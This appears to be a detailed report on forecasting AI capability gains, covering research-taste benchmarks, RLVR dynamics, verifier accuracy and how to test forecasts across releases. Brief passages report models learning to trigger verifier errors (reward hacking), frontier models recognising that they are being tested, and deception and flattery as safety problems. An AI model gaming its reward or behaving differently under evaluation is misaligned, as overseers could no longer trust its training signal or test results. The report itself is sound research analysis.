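Choosing which research to pursue is a good test of the forecasting rule because it matters greatly to AI developers and has no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could predict experts' preferences between two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart.

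Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, agreed with that researcher on 60% of the pairs. The other 18 models did no better than they might have by guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another expert would agree 77% of the time.

Even Fable 5's result is uncertain. With 92 pairs, its score is only about two standard errors above 50%. If 19 models all guessed independently, the best of them would do at least this well about 40% of the time. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, which is better evidence of some skill. The score also rose from 46% to 58% when the model had to score proposals one at a time, although both versions used the same pairs.

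The expert figure measures whether experts agree with each other, because nobody carried out the proposed research to see which project was more useful. Before the discussions, and without filtering for confidence, the experts agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time. They had about six minutes to assess each one. Baig and colleagues traced 23% of the disagreements to different expectations, such as whether a technique would work more widely, 21% to different views of what makes a project valuable, and 17% to someone misreading the proposal. An excellent judge of research could therefore disagree with many of the labels.

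Some of the models' errors were systematic, however. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. These biases would make the models risky sources of reward because, as Wilson and colleagues' experiments suggest, consistent errors don't cancel out during training as random ones can.

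*TastyBench*, an early-stage project from 2025, measured research quality by citations instead of expert opinion. Models were poor at predicting which papers would gain citations faster. But its creators suspect that citations are a flawed measure, so this failure is also hard to interpret.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured what happened when models directed experiments, and got a very different result. It contains eight AI research problems, on subjects such as selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning models. The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent does the programming. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computation on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem became the standard.

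The main measure is how quickly a model reaches a given result. If the expert needs 40 hours of computation and the model needs 20, the model gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of their final results, measured against the expert's, improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. At these rates, nine months would bring a 1.5-fold improvement in quality and an eightfold improvement on the other measure. The rates can differ this much because progress on a research problem usually slows as the work continues, so a small lead in quality can equal many hours of computation. Anyone forecasting rapid gains in research judgement therefore needs to specify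 which measure they mean.

Rapid progress at something uncheckable would count against Wei's law, which says that AI improves fastest where checking is easy. TasteVal isn't such a case, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily verified results. In TasteVal, the model sees a score after an experiment and can abandon a bad idea, whereas in TASTE it has to judge a plan without trying it. TasteVal also supplies the problem, while a judge in TASTE has to consider whether a problem is worth solving. A model could be very good at reaching a measurable goal and still be poor at choosing the goal.

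The difference in subject matter is a less likely explanation. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems propose training methods and data to reduce ten safety problems, including deception and excessive flattery, that public benchmarks already measure. The best methods reduced the problems significantly. Models can evidently do some useful safety research when they can use a benchmark to check whether an idea has worked.

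A more direct comparison would be to carry out both projects in each TASTE pair and test whether models or experts had better predicted the results. This would settle some disagreements about whether a technique works, but few about which problems matter most. It also couldn't assess research whose value depends on AI systems that don't exist yet.

### Does training on checkable tasks carry over?

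If skills learned with answer keys spread to open-ended work, the lack of a good verifier would matter less. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks, which suggests that these skills don't spread enough for open-ended performance to keep up. TASTE and TasteVal, which both tested many successive models, offer some support. The best models improved quickly on TasteVal, but on TASTE only one of 19 models released over about ten months was distinguishable from chance. However, TASTE is too small to detect modest progress reliably, and the two tests differ in many ways besides how easily answers can be checked.

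Shao and colleagues report that models trained with rewards for correct final answers in mathematics went from poor to nearly perfect at some competitions within a year. But these models still often wrote invalid proofs, and they didn't learn to judge proofs reliably. If training with answer keys doesn't reliably improve a model's proofs in the same subject, forecasters should be cautious about expecting it to improve the model's business strategy or literary style. Tan and colleagues also found that training on mathematics barely improved models' performance in programming and science.

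The skill of judging may carry over to new tasks more easily. Kwok and colleagues showed Qwen 3.6, a general-purpose model, pairs of videos of robots attempting the same task and asked which robot had made more progress. Without any special training for the task, Qwen was right 71% of the time when it gave ordinary whole marks, and 87% of the time with finer scores and repeated verdicts. The best specialised reward model in the comparison, trained on about 45,000 robot recordings, was right 81% of the time. However, a robot's progress is visible in a video, so this task is much closer to having an answer key than choosing between research proposals is.

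On TASTE, Fable 5 agreed with experts more when it reasoned more. This also hints at some transfer, since developers train models to reason at length largely on problems with checkable answers. But Fable 5 was the only one of five models that improved with more reasoning in both versions of the test. Researchers can't tell from released models how much of any improvement comes from checkable tasks, because developers may also train them with reward models and rubrics. To find out, a developer could train copies of one base model with and without the checkable tasks, then have experts compare their open-ended work without knowing which copy produced it.

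## Gradual progress or sudden jumps

A trend line can predict steady improvement, but not a sudden jump from almost always failing a task to usually succeeding. A forecaster who expects a successor to improve at a task therefore also needs to know whether the improvement will be gradual or sudden.

Averages over many problems suggest that progress will be gradual. Accuracy during RLVR usually follows a smooth curve, and improvement from repeated self-training tends to slow down. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* compares four training runs, and in all of them the second round added less than the first. On average, it added about a quarter as much on easy problems and a little over half as much on hard ones.

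Progress on an individual problem may be sudden. Once a model occasionally solves the problem, training makes success more common, which produces more correct answers to learn from.

Sudden jumps on individual problems and gradual progress on average can happen in the same run. If a thousand problems each improve suddenly but at different times, their average rises smoothly. If they all depend on one missing skill, many may improve together, and the average jumps too.

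Abrupt progress can come from how people score a task, training dynamics, a verifier that becomes accurate enough to be useful, or a new external checker. Measuring a model's current verification skill would give much better warning in some of these cases than in others.

### Why learning starts slowly

With 16 answers per group, RLVR gets a training signal from 1.6% of groups on a problem the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, and from 28% on a problem it solves once in 50. Improvement therefore tends to speed up once it has begun.

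Rad and colleagues calculate how quickly RLVR should raise the success rate s on a single problem if the checker makes no mistakes. The speed is proportional to

(s × (1 − s))^1.5

Under this formula, a problem's success rate rises fastest when it is at 50%. It rises about 46 times more slowly at 2% and about 4,000 times more slowly at 0.1%. Suppose a problem starts at 0.1% and eventually reaches 90%. Its success rate is below 1% for 63% of that time, and between 10% and 90% for only 16% of it. On an ordinary graph, the success rate looks flat and then shoots up, although the same formula applies throughout. The formula leaves out the effect of training on other problems. It also leaves out chance, which in a real run helps determine when the first few correct answers appear.

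A second reason for sudden jumps is that a mistake at any step of a long task can ruin the result. The table shows a task with 50 equally difficult steps, all of which have to be right.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task | Groups of 16 with a training signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 8% | 72% |
| 0.97 | 22% | 98% |
| 0.99 | 60% | nearly 100% |

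If a model's accuracy on each step of a 50-step task rises from 90% to 99%, its chance of completing the whole task rises from 0.5% to 60%. This assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects one.

### Scores that hide partial progress

In 2026, a researcher asked 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to write code reproducing an experiment from a 2018 paper on debate between AI systems. In that experiment, a small neural network tries to identify a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. Two debaters take turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, and both plan their moves with a tree search. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction, gave each model three attempts, and counted how many requirements each attempt met.

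Nearly every attempt before GPT-5 failed. Most attempts by GPT-5 and its successors passed, including all three by GPT-5.6. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, which could define the digit classifier, and o1 was the first to build a genuine search tree and debate. GPT-4.1 and o3 came close but made subtle mistakes, such as leaving out a minus sign, which made the two opponents cooperate.

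Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen on long tasks. If a model met each requirement independently 70% of the time, it would meet about 10 of the 14 on average but all 14 less than 1% of the time. At 95%, it would meet about 13 on average and all 14 49% of the time.

This is one task with few attempts, and the researcher wrote the list of requirements knowing what a correct solution looks like. In 2023, someone could have seen from the rising count that models were improving, but could not have predicted from it which release would first meet every requirement.

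The experiment also suggests that some tasks that seem hard to check may simply be too hard for current models to get partly right. In 2023, a developer might have thought that training with a verifier couldn't work on this task, because every attempt would have failed a test of the finished program. Once models wrote partly correct programs, developers could use the same 14 requirements to tell better attempts from worse ones.

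Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the arithmetic directly with RLVR in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on single operations in four algebraic systems, such as adding two distances written in a made-up code. They then tested the models on 800 problems that chained two to five operations, which the training had not included. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% afterwards. The average success rate on those problems was 60%.

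These models probably had some ability at the start. If a model gets each operation right 30% of the time, it gets five in a row right 0.24% of the time, so it has a 73% chance of failing 128 attempts in a row. Raising accuracy on each operation to 70% would raise success on all five to 17%. In the trained models, the product of the per-step accuracies closely tracked success on whole problems, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Accuracy on single operations would therefore have been a good warning sign.

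However, Wang and colleagues measured the models' success on these problems only before and after training, so the large change they found may not have been sudden. Llama and Gemma models also got worse at some operations they had already mastered, which would make any chain containing those operations less likely to succeed.

When an all-or-nothing score hides progress, measuring whether a model can judge complete answers gives little warning of a sudden jump. A weak model writes no complete answers worth selecting, so its generation-verification gap is zero even while its partial scores improve. Partial scores are a better guide, and collecting them requires a good list of requirements but not a model that is good at verification. Verification skill could become informative once a model's answers are nearly correct. If a model can spot a missing minus sign in someone else's program but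 still makes that mistake in its own, its successor may well stop making it.

### Gaps in the range of difficulty

Developers usually train models on problems of varying difficulty. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* that the range of difficulty determines whether progress is steady or abrupt.

One analysis uses a very simple transformer, the type of network behind language models, that has to follow a list of instructions. Each instruction changes the current state, and the model earns a reward only if the final state is correct. The model can already carry out any single instruction but has to learn which one to use at each step. It learns this from the reward alone when the lists are short, but with long lists the training signal is exponentially small at first.

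Training on a mixture of lengths can solve this problem. Practice on short lists makes each step more reliable, which also helps with longer lists. Huang and colleagues prove that the result depends on the ratio between one length and the next. If the ratio is moderate, the model starts learning from the longer lists while it is still learning from the shorter ones. If the ratio is very large, the model has to become almost perfect on the short lists before it can succeed on the long ones. By then it makes few mistakes on the short lists and learns from them very slowly, so a long plateau follows. Once its success rate on the longer lists reaches about 1%, the model masters them quickly.

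A simplified calculation shows why the ratio matters. If the model is equally accurate at every step of every list, its success rate on 20 steps is its 10-step success rate squared, and its success rate on 200 steps is its 10-step success rate raised to the 20th power.

| Success on 10 steps | Success on 20 steps | Success on 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 64% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 81% | 12% |
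| 99% | 98% | 82% |

When the model succeeds on half of the 10-step lists, it already produces many correct answers to 20-step lists but almost none to 200-step lists. In Huang and colleagues' theory, the difference is even larger, because a longer list also gives the model more wrong instructions to choose from.

When the simple model trained on lists of 5, 15 and 45 steps, learning passed efficiently from shorter lists to longer ones. When it trained on lists of only 5 and 35 steps, its success on the longer lists stayed near zero throughout, even though 35 steps is fewer than 45.

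They also ran experiments with real language models, which learned to multiply two numbers with the same number of digits. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct quickly reached more than 90% accuracy when they trained it only on three-digit numbers or only on four-digit numbers. With five-digit numbers alone, it learned nothing in 1,000 training steps. They then tried mixtures:

| Model | Mixture with small gaps | Mixture with large gaps |
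|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | every length from 3 to 9 digits | 3, 6 and 9 digits |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4, 6 and 10 digits | 4, 10 and 18 digits |

With small gaps, the models began to master each length soon after the one before it, and they made some progress even on the longest numbers. With large gaps, accuracy stayed flat for a long time on the next length and never rose above zero on the longest numbers.

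The comparison for the smaller model is more convincing because both mixtures end at nine digits. The mixture with large gaps even included more nine-digit problems, a third of the total rather than a seventh. For the larger model, the wider mixture also contained much harder problems, so the gap alone may not explain the model's failure at 18 digits. Accuracy on the longest numbers never rose, so these runs show the predicted plateau at that length but not the predicted jump.

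The theory covers only difficulty that comes from the number of steps, but a harder problem in mathematics or biology may require knowledge that the easier ones don't use. Still, the theory suggests that forecasters could usefully test the current model on a series of increasingly difficult problems. If the success rate falls gradually, the developer probably has suitable problems for extending the model's ability. If it drops straight from 90% to zero, the next improvement may take a long time and then come suddenly.

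### Plateaus, jumps and their warning signs

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, produced a clear jump on problems that a model had seemed unable to solve. They used Manufactoria, a puzzle game in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues turned the game into a new programming language, so no model could have seen the solutions before. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed every problem in all 128 attempts. They tried three ways of training it:

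- **Reward only for passing every test.** The model learned nothing because no program ever earned a reward.
- **Reward for the share of tests passed.** The model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than 0.01% of its programs passing every test.
- **Partial credit first, then reward only for passing every test.** After the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test for about 450 steps. Success then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

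The model may have been improving during the apparent plateau. Each training step used 768 programs. If 0.01% of them had passed every test, the model would have written one successful program about every 13 steps. At 1%, it would have written about eight per step. The success rate could therefore have risen a hundredfold while still looking like zero on the graph. A developer who plotted successes on a logarithmic scale might have anticipated the jump.

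Partial credit was a less reliable sign. On a harder family of puzzles, the share of tests passed also rose a little, but the model never learned to pass them all.

Practice on related puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if the puzzles used the right skill. The target family required the model to find a pattern in the tape. Practice on another pattern-matching family led to near-complete mastery, while practice on an about equally difficult family that treated the tape as a number did not. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a smooth range of difficulty is enough, because the easier problems also have to teach the skills that the harder ones require.

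In a second set of tasks, the model had to write programs that simulated bouncing objects. Its success on the training problems stayed near zero, then jumped to about 70% around step 200. Afterwards, it also solved 60–70% of problems that combined skills it had practised only separately, compared with almost none before. So one jump in training can produce jumps on several tasks that the training didn't include.

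Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, looked in a model's failed attempts for signs that it would soon solve a problem. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 1,024 mathematics problems for ten steps and examined its wrong answers. On problems the model was about to solve for the first time, these answers tended to show more uncertainty in the first fifth of the text, where the model still had several plausible ways to continue. On problems that stayed unsolved, it settled on one approach sooner.

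The difference is real but hard to use for forecasting. Zhu and colleagues ran two continuations from one checkpoint. The one with more early uncertainty solved 120 previously unsolved training problems, compared with 118 for the other, but it also lost 116 problems that the model had solved before, compared with 103. Its net gain was therefore 4 problems, compared with 15 for the other, although it had been expected to do better.

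The large number of losses also suggests that luck accounted for many of the apparent jumps. A problem counted as solved if any of 64 attempts was correct. A model with a 1% success rate on a problem would pass that test 47% of the time, so the result could change between tests even if the model didn't. Zhu and colleagues used their measure to decide how strongly to penalise different wrong answers, which raised pass@256 on AIME 2024 from 70% to 80%, a gain of three problems. Results with a Llama model were mixed, and they don't present the measure as a calibrated predictor.

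The most precise forecasts come from looking inside a model during training. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) studied how tiny language models learn to continue a repeated sequence by finding where it appeared earlier and copying what came next. Researchers already knew that a simpler mechanism, a part of the network that attends to the previous token, forms first. Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random starting conditions and recorded when this simpler mechanism appeared.

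The copying ability followed about 975 steps later, a warning of roughly 15% of the training run. The order in which the 30 models developed the mechanism almost perfectly matched the order in which they learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977. Training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only about 50 steps of warning. Early, partial success at copying came before the jump but didn't help predict its timing. Partial scores may therefore show that an ability is developing without showing when it will become reliable.

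Howe also tested for false alarms by training models that couldn't learn to copy. In the first artificial language, the mechanism never appeared in those models. In a second language, attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, and the mechanism appeared in all ten such models. Combining the mechanism with early signs of copying removed the false alarms.

The experiment covers only one ability, which has a known precursor, and its models learned from text prediction with no verifier. All 30 models acquired the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so even guessing the midpoint for every model would have been off by less than 900 steps. Most abilities that matter in large models have no identified precursor, and a laboratory usually trains a frontier model only once.

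None of these warning signs measures verification skill. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the tests already judged every program, so knowing how well the model could judge programs wouldn't have shown when the jump would come. A forecaster would learn more by measuring very low success rates with many samples and checking performance on closely related problems. Several of the signs are visible only during training. Outsiders see only finished releases, so steady improvement can look to them like a jump.

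### When a verifier becomes useful

Verification skill is a much better warning sign when the model's own judgements supply the reward. Training then helps only if the verifier's true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate, so a small improvement in the verifier can change training from making the model worse to making it better.

The improvement may still be slow at first, because the speed of learning depends on T − F. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as long when T − F is 0.5 as it does with a perfect verifier. By the same rule, it would take about 20 times as long when T − F is 0.05. So a verifier that has only just become useful may produce little visible progress within a normal training budget.

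*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports the effects of random errors in the verdicts of software tests. The table shows runs in which the verifier rejected correct programs and accepted incorrect ones at the same rate.

| Error rate | T − F | Best average score on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.892 |
| 15% | 0.7 | 0.899 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.869 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.851 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.781 |

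At a 50% error rate, the verdicts are no better than coin tosses, so 0.781 is presumably close to what the model can achieve without learning which programs are correct. Above that baseline, a verifier with a 40% error rate still provided well over half the benefit of one with a 5% error rate. Progress may thus depend heavily on whether a verifier is informative at all, and much less on whether it is good or excellent. But these are the best scores from each run, and all the runs used the same random seed, so small differences between them mean little.

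Real verifier errors often do more harm than random ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and found that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger may cause learning to plateau or collapse, sometimes even if they are rare at the start. A verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore only a rough guide to what will happen in training.

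The threshold can also move as the generator improves. Zhou and colleagues found that one verifier accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong answers but 83% of a strong model's. If it accepted 80% of correct answers from both, T − F would fall from 0.48 to −0.03, so the verifier would help to train the weak model but harm the strong one. A forecaster should therefore measure T and F on answers from each new model that the developer is about to train. If T − F for a task is rising towards zero from one model to the next, self-training may soon start to work on that task.

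Other experiments support the idea that a better verifier can restart progress. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) compares filters for self-training while keeping the training method the same, and attributes the difference in results to the share of accepted answers that are correct. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a trained verifier gave the generator feedback on its attempts, while an external check still determined the reward. The generator improved beyond the point where ordinary RLVR had stalled, and it kept the improvement when later run without the verifier. A test of the original model's verification skill would not have predicted this improvement, because the developers first trained the verifier to be better.

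Verification skill can also cause a jump by letting a model fix mistakes while it is still working on an answer. Suppose a model gets each of 50 steps right 90% of the time, then learns to notice and fix half of its mistakes without introducing new ones. Its accuracy per step rises to 95%, and its success on the whole task rises from 0.5% to 8%. If it fixes nine out of ten mistakes, success rises to 60%. For long tasks, it may be more useful to measure how often a model catches mistakes in half-finished answers than how well it judges complete ones.

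### When someone builds a new checker

A new external checker can make a whole class of tasks suitable for RLVR at once. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of engineering problem in 5% of attempts, but checking each design takes an expert several days. If someone builds a fast and accurate simulator, it will immediately identify both successes and failures in 56% of groups of 16 attempts. If the model succeeds in only 0.01% of attempts, the figure is 0.16%, and the simulator will make little difference at first.

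The largest jumps should therefore occur where a model already has some ability that nobody has been able to train efficiently. Without a checker, this potential builds up over several releases. Formal mathematics was the opposite case, because Lean could check proofs long before AI systems became good at writing them.

Using an existing checker in a new way can have the same effect. In Sun and colleagues' puzzle experiment, the tests stayed the same, but scoring each program by how many it passed let the model start learning. This failed on the harder family, so a finer score doesn't always make a task learnable.

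Measuring a model's current verification skill gives almost no direct warning of this kind of jump, because the new checker doesn't rely on the model's judgement. There may be an indirect connection if models help to write the tests or build the simulator. It would be more useful to have experts grade a few hundred of the current model's answers on tasks that still lack an automatic checker. If the model succeeds on a task several per cent of the time, a checker for that task could quickly lead to large gains. It would still be unclear whether anyone is building one, and outsiders may not find out until a developer releases a model trained with it.

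## Testing the forecast on successive model releases

No published study appears to have measured how well one release judges answers on a range of tasks and then checked whether the next release improved most on the tasks the earlier one judged best. The closest evidence, from Davidson and colleagues on facts and from Duan on mathematics problems, comes from individual training runs, and Duan did not measure verification. Successive releases can differ in many more ways than a model does before and after a single training run, so the forecast needs its own test, which anyone with access to two successive models could run.

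### What a fair test requires

1. **Fix the tasks.** Both models should get the same questions, tools and time limits. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, show how much the tools matter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified with their simple agent program, and 62% with the best public program known to use that model. Switching programs between releases could look like a 29-point gain.
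2. **Match the candidate answers.** The same generators should write the answers for every task, and half the answers should be correct. Otherwise a model may seem better at judging one task only because a weaker generator made more obvious mistakes there.
3. **Score judging and answering separately.** The forecaster needs the model's starting accuracy and its true and false positive rates. A single figure for the gap mixes all three.
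4. **Record the predictions before the release.** Changing how researchers ask for a verdict can change even the sign of a gap. A forecaster who chose the method afterwards could probably find one that fitted.
5. **Predict the gain.** The successor's level is too easy to predict from the current model's level.

The forecaster should also have the model judge its own answers, because its own mistakes may be harder for it to spot than those in a shared set.

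Recording the kind of gain also helps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes three kinds: solving a task that earlier models couldn't, solving it more reliably, and solving it with less text. Newer models improved mainly in the first two ways. Verification skill seems more likely to predict gains in reliability, because a model that sometimes solves a task already produces correct answers that it could select.

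The test also needs many tasks. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between verification skill and gain requires about 85 tasks, and a correlation of 0.5 requires about 30. Most of Duan's signals correlated with gain at between 0.2 and 0.5, so a forecaster would learn very little from comparing half a dozen benchmarks.

### An invented example

All the figures in this table are invented. They show how verification accuracy can seem to predict a successor's performance without helping to predict how much it improves on the earlier model.

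| Task | Current model's accuracy | Current model's verification accuracy | Successor's accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 55% | 38% | 18 |
| B | 20% | 65% | 42% | 22 |
| C | 50% | 70% | 70% | 20 |
| D | 50% | 80% | 70% | 20 |
| E | 80% | 85% | 92% | 12 |
| F | 80% | 95% | 88% | 8 |

The current model's own accuracy is a better predictor of its successor's accuracy than its verification accuracy is, with a correlation of 0.99 compared with 0.92. The forecaster could therefore have made the prediction without the verification test.

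Verification accuracy correlates with gain at −0.76. The model judges best on the tasks it already does well, and those have the least room for improvement, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that good judgement holds a model back.

To allow for this, the forecaster can compare tasks with the same starting accuracy. The model's verification accuracy is ten points higher on B than on A, on D than on C, and on F than on E. B gains four points more than A, D gains the same as C, and F gains four points less than E. These differences average to zero, so verification accuracy is uncorrelated with gain once starting accuracy is controlled for. If verification accuracy helped predict gain beyond what starting accuracy predicts, B, D and F would tend to gain more than their partners.

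Comparing tasks on which the model starts with the same accuracy is safer than using a linear adjustment for starting accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found that verification accuracy on easy problems rose steeply among models that solved more than about 90% of them. On hard mathematics problems, verification accuracy levelled off at around 65%. A linear adjustment could miss such bends, so an effect of starting ability could be mistaken for an effect of verification.

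### What else changes between releases

Even a well-designed test can mislead if something other than verification skill determines where a model improves. Developers may favour tasks that are easy to check or valuable to customers when they choose which practice environments to build. If models also judge those tasks well, verification skill will correlate with improvement even if it doesn't cause any of it.

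Some evidence suggests that developers specialise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) predicted each model's benchmark scores from its general capability. Anthropic's Claude models tended to score higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse.

New data is another possible cause of a successor's improvement. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of each year's public data and published training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better recipes. The models were tiny and the tests easy, so the ratio may be different for frontier models. Whatever the ratio, a test of the current model can't show what data its developer will add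 next.

A release may also learn from a larger model, a process called distillation. Davidson and colleagues found that smaller models in the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families rarely had factual knowledge that the larger ones lacked. The smaller models kept more of the ability to accept true statements than of the ability to reject false ones. A small model's successor could therefore improve because it had a better teacher, regardless of how well the small model itself judged answers.

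Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Epoch AI's summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

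Kaplan's comparison of pretraining loss with later performance shows that a measurement taken early in development can miss a lot. Loss helps forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning. In Kaplan's figures, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4o and o1 also had almost the same loss as each other, but scored 127 and 142.5.

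Testing GPT-4o's judgement could not have revealed that OpenAI was about to scale up reinforcement learning. In a recent addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. He suggests that each company sped up when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

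A current model's verification skill might still help predict which tasks benefit most from such a change. Researchers can test this by subtracting each release's average gain from its gain on each task. The test should also include models from several developers, so that one company's priorities don't determine the result.

The tasks need to be hard enough to leave the successor room to improve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of reproducing published research on which AI systems went from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Davidson and colleagues also observed that frontier models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which could affect one release more than the next.

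### Grading and writing proofs in 2025

Mathematical proofs offer a partial test in hindsight. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) asked 13 people with experience of the International Mathematical Olympiad or its national selection rounds to grade 5,062 proofs by six AI models. They then asked models to grade 292 of these proofs, 36% of which were correct.

OpenAI's o3 agreed with the human grade on 83% of the proofs and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 85%. A model that rejected every proof would have scored 64%, so both had some skill, though less than it would seem from the raw figures. Two people grading the same proof agreed 90% of the time. The models did worse when grading their own proofs, with 77% for o3 and 79% for Gemini.

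On a set of difficult competition problems, o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, wrote a correct proof 26% of the time. When it compared eight of its own proofs in pairs and chose the best, the chosen proof was correct 47% of the time. This is a generation-verification gap of 21 percentage points, so the forecasting rule would have predicted a clear improvement in the next models' proofs.

The predicted improvement appeared later in 2025, when DeepSeekMath-V2 succeeded on Olympiad problems, but that model came from a different developer. Comparing successive models from one company tests the forecast more directly. OpenAI's o3 graded proofs nearly as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro but wrote them much less reliably. The two models reached the right answer about equally often on problems with a numerical answer, but requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's score by about 8 points and o3's by almost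 30. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Dekoninck and colleagues cite other benchmarks on which it wrote proofs about as well as Gemini or slightly better. GPT-5 also graded proofs better than o3, agreeing with people 89% of the time.

This fits the rule, but a forecaster could have made the same prediction without measuring verification. o3 trailed a competitor at a skill its developer had good reason to improve, and a model that already writes some correct proofs has examples to learn from and room to get better.

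Measuring verification differently would also have led to the opposite forecast. Shao and colleagues, who graded proofs on a three-point scale, found no such gap in existing models. Dekoninck and colleagues mention an earlier study in which models also graded poorly, but it used older models, fewer problems and a finer scale. A forecaster in 2025 could have found support for either prediction, which is a good reason to choose the method in advance.

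Checkability would have wrongly predicted that models at the time were better at writing formal proofs, which a computer can check, than proofs in ordinary language. The best model for formal proofs that Dekoninck and colleagues considered solved fewer than 19% of the problems in PutnamBench, which come from an American undergraduate competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct proofs in ordinary language for almost 83% of a sample of those problems.

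One case can show that the rule is plausible and that its prediction depends on the measurement, but not how often the rule works. This is especially true of proof-writing, which is a natural example to choose because models improved so much at it. A fair record would include tasks where models judged answers well but their successors hardly improved.

### Forecasts that verification has to beat

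A verification signal is useful only if it improves on simpler forecasts. One of these needs nothing but current benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale using the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Suppose several benchmarks have the same slope, and the next model improves enough to raise a score of 50% to 73%. The formula then predicts a rise from 5% to 13% on a hard benchmark and from 90% to 96% on an easy one. Because the formula forecasts where the successor will gain most without using verification skill, verification skill improves the forecast only if it explains some of the remaining differences.

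The same scale can help predict how much better the next model will be. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models' capability had grown by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as its Capabilities Index, on which the leading model scored 147.5 in June 2025 and 155.1 that December. A straight line through those two points predicts a score of 162.5 for 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, released that day, scored 162.5.

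The exact match is partly luck, because each score has a margin of error of two or three points. Trends can also change. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, so a straight line fitted to earlier data would have predicted too little progress.

Pimpale and colleagues, from Apollo Research and the training programme MATS, forecast individual benchmarks. They used release dates to predict a model's Elo rating, which is based on people's choices between answers from different models, and then used the rating to predict its benchmark score. On earlier models, the typical error was about 9.5 percentage points. In early 2025 they forecast the following scores for January 2026:

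| Benchmark | Simple agent program | Best available agent program |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity challenges) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; 1 = human expert) | 0.73 | – |

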